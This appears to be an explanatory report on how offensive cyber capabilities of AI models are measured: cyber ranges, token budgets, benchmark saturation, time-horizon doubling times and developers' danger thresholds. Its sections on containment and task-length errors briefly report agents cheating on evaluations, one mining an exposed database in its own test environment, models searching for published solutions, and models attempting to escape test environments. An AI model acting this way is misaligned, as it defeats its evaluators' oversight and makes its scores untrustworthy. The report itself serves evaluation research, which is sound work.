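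The chances of success at each step of an attack chain multiply, which helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to solved within months. Suppose an agent gets one try at each of 32 equally hard steps. At 90% reliability per step, it finishes about 3% of the time. It needs 96.3% reliability to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Real agents can go back and retry, and real steps vary in difficulty, but a small gain in reliability per step can still make an agent that almost always failed succeed often.

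AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The new Mythos Preview checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial systems.

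### What a token budget hides

AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt at an isolated challenge when comparing new models with old ones, and up to 50 million when testing what a model can do. The Last Ones has a cap of 100 million. These limits greatly affect the scores.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates on AISI's tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over 5 points. Someone who saw only the score at 2 million tokens might conclude that the model was nearly useless for the task.

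A cap on the tokens an agent can use makes it fail the hardest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs increase roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. About 8% of AISI's isolated challenges needed at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

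The understatement is also worst for the newest models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models generally make better use of large token budgets than their predecessors, so two models could look similar under a tight cap and very different without it. The paper recommends publishing a curve of success against tokens instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

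McFadyen and colleagues also see some use in the low end of the curve, because it indicates what attackers with little money could do. Actual prices weaken this defence of small caps, because almost any attacker could afford even a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones, which cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60.

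Buying more tokens for each attempt is not always worthwhile. With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. An attacker who could retry freely would set roughly the same limit.

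### Zero Energy

AISI planted a route to the goal in The Last Ones, so an agent searching that network is looking for something that certainly exists. AISI's next major range had no planted route, so even its builders had no particular route in mind for an agent to find.

This range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network is "hardened", meaning its builders followed many standard defensive practices. The agents received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

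AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, gives results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, Sol had come close to finishing The Last Ones. This is good evidence that Zero Energy is a much harder test, though AISI acknowledges that it can't quantify the difference.

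GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building one.

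At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have counted as failures under the 50-million-token cap that AISI uses for isolated challenges, because the median successful run used 73.1 million tokens.

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its ranges before.

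With so few runs, the success rates are uncertain. This table gives a 95% confidence interval for each of the completions above.

| Range | Model | Completed | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
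| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The two intervals for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap so much that luck alone could explain the rise from 3 to 6. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. On Zero Energy, Sol always failed and the Astra models always succeeded, a difference that luck can't plausibly explain.

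### How the conditions move the results

AISI tested the three models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026, abstract). The scores therefore overstate what someone with an ordinary account could get the product to do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and it vets customers who want broader access. Testing without safeguards is still the right way to measure what the model itself can do, because safeguards are a separate layer whose strength can vary between products.

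None of the three ranges had active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system to investigate and respond. The lack of defenders makes success easier, and some evidence suggests the effect is large. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on isolated challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion (avoiding detection). Sol scored 51% on evasion, so the newer model had barely improved at the skill that matters most when defenders are watching. A 15-hour run also gives a security team plenty of time to act, though a company without one would be in much the same position as the ranges.

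The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy all leave out some or all of the work of breaking into a network, which makes them too easy as tests of a complete attack from outside. The first two start with the attacker already inside. Zero Energy was meant to be more demanding, but a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start. They still had no passwords or other credentials, but AISI describes their position as assumed compromise, meaning that the attacker already has a foothold. This limitation matters much less when the attacker is an employee or has bought access from another criminal.

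The mistake weakens the Zero Energy result but doesn't fully explain it. Sol failed every time on the same range, so the accidental opening alone was not enough to solve it. Nobody can tell from these runs whether the Astra models would have found a way in from outside.

Some smaller conditions also helped the models. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems' latest software updates were from before September 2026, at least two months before the tests. The models also only had to gain control, while a real attacker may then need to stay hidden for weeks or do damage.

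Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access and no human to steer them, and AISI thinks larger budgets or better supporting software could have improved the results. It also says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It is unclear whether the network's small size made the test easier or harder. The network had no cloud systems or real users, which gave an agent fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

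Thesis9 reports that AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do on this range, but the results are not a floor for attacks on defended companies, because a security team could push the success rate well below what AISI measured. AISI also did not measure uplift to human attackers.

### Specific targets and broad ones

Every test described so far gives the agent a particular system to attack. In early 2026, CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, reported on a study in which agents' success rates "fell sharply" when they had to choose their own targets (*Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets*).

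In the same study that reported cost per success, Wiz and Irregular built ten challenges modelled on real security incidents, and an experienced penetration tester solved all of them first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each solved the same nine, at less than $10 per success. In a second version, the researchers gave the agents the whole web domain that hosted the challenges and told them to look for weaknesses anywhere in it. The agents no longer found all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

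Wiz Research and Irregular attribute this to poor prioritisation. The agents jumped between parts of the domain and rarely followed up a promising lead, while the human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared. In a separate investigation of a real incident, an agent spent about an hour on the few leads it had received and found nothing. A person who started again with a wider search found the cause in about five minutes.

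CTech's wording is stronger than the published figures support. The study calls the drop noticeable but gives no overall success rate for the broad version, so the size of the drop is unknown. The extra cost would not deter an attacker, since a success still cost between $1 and $10. The study does show that these agents, from mid to late 2025, were bad at deciding where to look.

Wiz and Irregular add that later models have gone further, but they give no figures, and nobody has published a re-run of the broad version. The indirect evidence is mixed. On Zero Energy, the Astra models were given only an objective and had to work out their own route, which takes much of the judgement the 2025 agents lacked. But the agent that worked alone in Yu and colleagues' trial stayed with a target that led nowhere. Both tests also took place inside a single network, and none of these results measures how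 well an agent can choose which of a thousand organisations to attack.

Agents have another advantage in capture-the-flag challenges, because finding the hidden text confirms that they have succeeded. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that without such a marker, agents reported more false successes and exaggerated minor findings. They therefore expect noisier results against real systems, although an attacker can often define a clear sign of success there too.

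### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. On Irregular's isolated network-attack challenges, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, which makes the two models look nearly equal. On Zero Energy, a harder test, Astra always succeeded and Sol always failed. The isolated challenges could not show a lead of more than six points over Sol, because Sol had already scored 94%.

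AISI's isolated challenges are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was completing the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. Partly for that reason, AISI keeps the cap, which holds models below their full ability so that the test can still rank them.

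Tests that use old vulnerabilities may also overstate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older vulnerabilities may have been easier to exploit, or the model's training data may have included material about them. Either way, the 100% score is a poor guide to how well the model would exploit new vulnerabilities.

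AI now saturates tests fast enough to disrupt planning. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company considered public cyber benchmarks "useless" by the end of 2025. Its agents, with extra training and human expertise, had beaten them all within four weeks. Slater has a commercial reason to say this, since Armadin sells attack simulations run by AI, but AISI's experience supports him. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but two models reached the maximum the first time it was used.

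Success rate is the first measure to stop distinguishing between models. On Zero Energy, it can't separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but the older model took 2.8 times as long and cost 2.6 times as much. Time and cost have no ceiling of 100%, so they remain informative after every run succeeds. Slater likewise wants the next generation of tests to record how much effort an attack takes.

### Harder tests and their price

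Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a way to grade whole attack scenarios instead of single tasks. Some of these scenarios would take an expert weeks or months. AI models should take longer to reach near-perfect scores on longer scenarios, but each run uses more tokens, and evaluators need many runs to get a reliable success rate.

AISI plans to split the next version of Zero Energy into two tests, one that starts outside the network and one that starts with a foothold inside. Comparing the results would show how much the accidental access helped. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs from inside and 45% from outside, it must be getting in about half the time (45 ÷ 90).

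Comparing two starting points requires more runs. By the sample-size formula used for human trials, evaluators would need about 30 runs from each start to detect a fall in the success rate from 100% to 80%, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs in all. At its median cost per run, 60 runs would cost about $10,000. Judging by the medians, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy probably cost about $7,000 in total. Both sums are small compared with the five months of specialist work it took to build the range.

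Containing the models adds to that work. Wiz and Irregular found that one agent, having run out of approaches to try on its target, explored its own test environment and obtained the answer from a database that the evaluators had left exposed. If they had not noticed, they would have recorded a success at a task the agent had failed. Slater told Axios that models' attempts to escape test environments are making evaluation harder more generally.

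Adding active defenders would do the most to make tests realistic, but would also be the hardest change. AISI has said since April 2026 that it will build ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that gets past an inexperienced team may be easily stopped by a bank's security team.

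Human defenders also learn from each attack they face, so a second model might score lower only because the team has had practice. Using a new team for each model would solve this, but it would be expensive. An AI defender could play every match the same way, but evaluators would have to choose between keeping an old defender, which makes scores comparable from year to year, and upgrading it, which shows how attackers would fare against current defences. A cheaper first step would be to count the alarms an agent sets off and end the run after a certain number. This would penalise careless attacks without a defending team, though it would not show whether anybody would have responded in time.

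## How is a rate of progress calculated, and how far can it be trusted?

Because tests saturate so quickly, most estimates of the speed of progress use time horizons instead of success rates. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the time horizon of the best models on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

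Other researchers have applied the method to hacking and published doubling times from 4.7 to 9.8 months. Over three years, time horizons would grow about 13-fold at the slowest rate and about 200-fold at the fastest.

### From human times to a doubling time

METR first hires professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If METR has no timings for a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

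Models mostly succeed at tasks that take a person seconds and fail at many that take a day. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the time a person needs for the task. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and it determines the 80% time horizon:

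80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is three hours, the 80% horizon is 45 minutes when β is 1 and 18 minutes when β is 0.6. The gap between the two horizons can be wide for real models too. On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. With only two models, the sum is simple:

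doubling time = months between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

A rise from 15 minutes to two hours is eightfold, or three doublings. If that rise takes 15 months, the doubling time is five months. METR uses an exponential because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola for models released between 2019 and March 2025.

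A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate used to set a horizon is an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where retrying would help an attacker.

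### The published doubling times

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI first estimated the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound. The 50% horizon, based on experts' estimates of task length, had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared.

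Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, obtained two figures from the same data, 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024 (Clark, 2026, quoting the Lyptus report in *Import AI 452*). Lyptus used 291 tasks and had ten offensive security professionals calibrate the time estimates.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) gives an earlier figure of about five months. Peters, a software engineer, paid for the study himself and describes it as a rough research note written mainly to learn. He gave each model one attempt per task and estimated most of the human times with AI assistance.

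For comparison, AISI recalculated the trend in METR's software results from late 2024 and got 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Period | Reliability | Human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2023 to 2025 | 50% and 80% | Expert estimates |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | Since late 2024 | 80% | Over a third timed |
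| Lyptus, long period | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | Since 2019 | 50% | Estimates calibrated by professionals |
| Lyptus, short period | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | Since 2024 | 50% | Estimates calibrated by professionals |
| Peters, July 2025 | 5 months | 5.3-fold | Since 2019 | 50% | Mostly AI-assisted estimates |
| METR's software tasks, recalculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold | Since late 2024 | 80% | Mostly timed |

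The estimates that start in 2024 are fairly close, at 4.2, 4.7 and 5.7 months, so much of the disagreement in the table comes from the choice of period. AISI also moved its starting date when it revised its estimate from 8 months to 4.7, so the revision doesn't mean that progress became 70% faster between November and February.

Peters's figure is the exception, because he also starts in 2019 but gets a doubling time roughly half of Lyptus's 9.8 months. The two studies probably differ because of how they scored GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that could barely follow an instruction. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds. Peters's newest model came out 67 months after the date he gives for GPT-2, which allows about 13 doublings at five months each. Halving his final horizon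 of six minutes that many times gives GPT-2 a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, well below the length of his shortest task.

Peters also gave the two oldest models a score of zero on all the hacking challenges instead of running them. Their horizons therefore depend on very short exercises, such as completing a command, which show little about the ability to attack anything. Yet these two models strongly influence a trend that starts in 2019, because they are so far from the rest.

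The two studies aren't independent. Peters says in Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the grants he received after the first study led to the formation of Lyptus and to its study with ten professionals. Between the two studies, he published a plan to fix the first one's weaknesses. It called for three to five runs per task and time estimates from a professional. It also called for tasks built on real vulnerabilities, because all of the longer tasks in the first study came from competitions. The Lyptus figures should therefore replace the five-month one. METR, AISI and Lyptus used different tasks, which makes their rough agreement since 2024 more convincing, but they share a method, so any error in it would affect all three.

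Time horizons from different studies are not comparable enough to plot on one chart. The best models Peters tested had a horizon of six minutes in mid-2025, and the best Lyptus tested had a horizon of a little over three hours in February 2026. That is a 31-fold rise in about eight months, or a doubling every seven weeks, far faster than the trend within either study. Most of the rise must come from differences in the tasks, the human completion times and the limits on the models. For mid-2025, AISI found a 50% horizon of over an hour, ten times what Peters found.

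Peters's figure is low partly because he took many of his times from the first team to solve a challenge in a competition. A reader pointed out that typical experts would take longer. Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap between his six minutes and METR's figure of about an hour for software. METR's times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

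### Where the trend starts

METR's data show how much the starting date matters. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated doubling times for three periods.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

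With the new tasks, the doubling time is less than half as long if the trend starts in 2024 instead of 2019. The choice of tasks also matters, as the second row shows. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend over the same period look steeper. The figure in the first row didn't change, partly because METR reused old measurements for the earliest models.

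A recent period is more relevant if the way companies build models has changed, and the arrival of reasoning models gives AISI a good reason to start in late 2024. But a short period makes the slope much less certain. Suppose eight models are released at even intervals over 16 months, and each measured horizon is typically off by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. If the fitted doubling time is 4.7 months, the 95% interval runs from about 3.6 to 6.8 months. If the eight models were instead spread over six years, with the same measurement errors, a fitted doubling time of 9.8 months would have an interval of about 8.6 to 11.5 months. The longer trend is more precise, but it averages over years in which the rate seems to have changed.

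AISI tested whether its estimate depends on any single model by recalculating it with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no one model produced the trend, but the range is too narrow to serve as a margin of error. Every recalculation used the same tasks, human times and token budget, so the range doesn't reflect errors in those. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months, for the doubling time on its new tasks since 2023. That interval accounts for chance in the selection of tasks, but not for errors in the human times.

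### From 16 minutes to eight hours

Extrapolating AISI's two rates to eight-hour tasks gives dates 16 months apart. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times longer, so reaching the same success rate on tasks of that length would take 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30). At eight months per doubling, that would take 39 months, until about December 2028, while at 4.7 months per doubling it would take 23 months, until about August 2027.

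In April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more in AISI's set of isolated challenges. Taken at face value, this implies a doubling time of about six weeks.

If Sonnet 4.5 was below the trend line for its date, the extrapolation started too low and gave dates that were too late. But for a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months to reach eight hours by April 2026, it would have had to be at nearly three hours in September 2025, more than ten times Sonnet 4.5's result. Starting from a below-trend model is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

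A more serious problem is that AISI has only six tasks that take eight hours or more. If they were a random sample of all such tasks, six successes out of six would be compatible with a model that can solve only 54% of them. Repeating the attempts doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from which six tasks AISI happened to have.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well. It solved five of the six tasks on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. Because models from two companies got similar results, the results are less likely to be a fluke of one model. However, both models faced the same six tasks, which may be easier for AI than other tasks that take humans as long.

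### Errors in the length of tasks

AISI has timed experts on over a third of its tasks but has few timings for the six longest. METR likewise has timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Long tasks are expensive to time, and people may fail or decline to finish them, so the human times are least reliable at the lengths that matter most for the newest models.

METR checked how reliable its task timings were by comparing repeated timings of the same tasks. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the best estimate of the true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. A task that a researcher estimates at eight hours could therefore take as little as two hours or as much as 32.

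If every human time were recorded as twice its true length, every horizon would also be twice too long, and the doubling time would stay the same. The rate is wrong when the error varies with task length. At 4.7 months per doubling, horizons double 3.4 times in 16 months. If the times were correct for short tasks but twice too long for long ones, one of those doublings would be false, and the remaining 2.4 would give a doubling time of 6.7 months. Over six years, the same mistake would change a doubling time of seven months to only about 7.7 months.

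METR suspects an error of this kind. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to include some whose times are too long by chance, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

The fitted curve also gives odd results when a model is close to the limit of the test. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Longer tasks would constrain the other end of the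 curve, but METR had none over 30 hours, and it described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

A handful of tasks can also have a large effect on a horizon estimate. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. The drop comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

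AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't observe how quickly Mythos Preview's success would decline on longer tasks. The vertical axis of AISI's chart runs to four days, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The upper part of that chart is extrapolated from shorter tasks.

Cheating adds an error that has grown with recent models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. Peters had the same problem on a smaller scale and caught models searching the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access. Cheating is especially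 awkward for cyber tests, because exploiting a flaw in the test environment is forbidden but takes some of the skill the test is meant to measure.

### The token budget

Lyptus first measured GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, with two million tokens per task and got a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the horizon was 10.5 hours. That 3.4-fold rise is about 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months of new releases at Lyptus's recent rate of progress.

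AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is close to Lyptus's lower budget, so the 16-minute figure for Sonnet 4.5 understates what the model could do with more tokens. Peters instead limited the number of tool uses to 15 or 25 per hacking challenge, even though some of the challenges had taken the winning teams many hours. That may be another reason his horizons were so short.

A tight token limit can make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues found. If a larger budget tripled every model's horizon, the doubling time would not change. But suppose it raises an old model's horizon from 1 hour to 1.5, and that of a model released nine months later from 3 hours to 10. The doubling time is then 5.7 months under the tight limit and 3.3 months under the loose one. Lyptus's researchers also think they are underestimating the rate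 of progress. Their result for GPT-5.3 Codex covers only one model, so it cannot establish this by itself, but together with McFadyen and colleagues' finding it makes an underestimate likely.

Even with a fixed token limit, the test changes if the software around the model improves. After AISI spent two weeks refining the instructions and tools it gave a model, the model reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it needed without those refinements. AISI therefore uses simple agent software as well as a fixed token limit when it measures time horizons, although a real attacker can use better software and more tokens.

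The effect may also be specific to hacking. AISI notes that METR's results suggest extra tokens do not keep helping on all software tasks. If so, token limits lower AISI's cyber horizons more than METR's software horizons, and the similarity between the 4.7-month and 4.2-month figures is partly a coincidence.

### A jump or a faster trend

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above both of AISI's trend lines, and AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In July, AISI still described them as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed.

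A one-off jump and a faster trend can't be told apart at first because both pass through the same point. Suppose the old trend, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, predicts a horizon of one hour, and a new model reaches four. If this is a one-off jump, growth continues at the old rate from the higher level, and the best model six months later has a horizon of about ten hours. If horizons have started to double every two months, it has a horizon of 32 hours. METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so the measured horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 19 hours in the first case and from 16 to 64 in the second, and these ranges overlap. A test whose longest task takes 12 hours could not measure a 32-hour horizon.

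More models and longer tasks are needed to settle the question. AISI's cyber ranges can't yet help, because AISI had only two when it published these results. That is too few to fit a curve to, so it leaves them out of its time horizons. The evidence since then comes mostly from software. In November 2026, METR released updated results with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

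Growth at that rate is tenfold per year, compared with about sevenfold for a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is evidence against the idea that progress stalled after the spring of 2026, at least on software. It is weaker evidence that the trend sped up, because METR changed its tasks again, and the previous change had shortened the estimated doubling time for the same period by a fifth.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that the fast trend is temporary. It attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Companies had been devoting a growing share of their computing power to this training. Once that share is large it can't keep growing as quickly, so the post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction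 runs to the end of 2027.

The disagreement about reinforcement learning shows why AISI says that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The calculation uses only release dates and test results, so it can't show when a change in computing power, training methods or funding will alter the rate. Anyone who uses the trend for planning has to assume that these factors will continue much as before.

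Even researchers who know the data well can underestimate progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post, a METR researcher calls forecasts made a month earlier "much too conservative". At the time of the forecasts, the longest 50% horizon on software tasks was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR then measured Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 12 hours even after METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent results. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, but the old trend implied that a 12-hour model would arrive around August.

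The newest software results also show the limits of a trend measured on tasks that a computer can grade. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work that takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AISI's isolated challenges have a clear sign of success, so their doubling time describes progress on tasks that a computer can grade. There is no published doubling time for choosing a worthwhile target or deciding when to abandon one.

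## How do developers decide that a model has reached a dangerous level?

Test scores and time horizons change gradually, but a developer has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers decide by comparing the model with the capability thresholds in their published safety frameworks. Most of these thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge whether the test results fit the description.

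*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, compares ways to set a threshold for dangerous models. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. A threshold based on the risk itself would be the most relevant, but nobody can estimate such risks reliably. Most developers use a compromise between the two, a threshold based on what the model can do.

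### Help for a person, or an attack by the model alone

Cyber thresholds mainly concern either how much a model helps a person, usually someone with limited skill, or what the model can do without human guidance. This table compares four developers' thresholds. The Amazon and Anthropic entries are the definitions the Forum listed as of January 2026.

| Developer | Threshold, in short | Kind | Compared with |
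|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Help for a person | Other public research and tools |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Help for a person | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | Ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks | Both | Nothing stated |
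| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Mostly the model alone | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | The model alone | Nothing |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and one for automated research. None concerns hacking, so no cyber test result can cross a threshold in that policy. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a Californian law.

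A developer needs different evidence for each kind of threshold. It can show what a model does alone just by running it, but to show uplift it has to compare people with and without the model. RAND's trial of 157 people, which made this comparison, could not confirm even an 18-point gain. OpenAI's cyber evidence for GPT-6 Astra includes no trial with human participants.

The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline that excludes generative AI, which gives the new model in the earlier invented example an uplift of 25 points. The uplift could be only 5 points by Amazon's baseline, which may count last year's model among the available tools. Thresholds for what a model does alone avoid this problem, but the standard they set can also change over time. If defenders use AI to fix their systems, a "hardened" target in 2027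 will be harder to break into than one in 2026.

Most of the frameworks contain little about expert attackers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that highly skilled, well-resourced groups may be able to do the most harm, even if they gain less from a model. Microsoft's framework is an exception because its top level includes helping such a group attack hardened targets in new ways.

### OpenAI's Critical level

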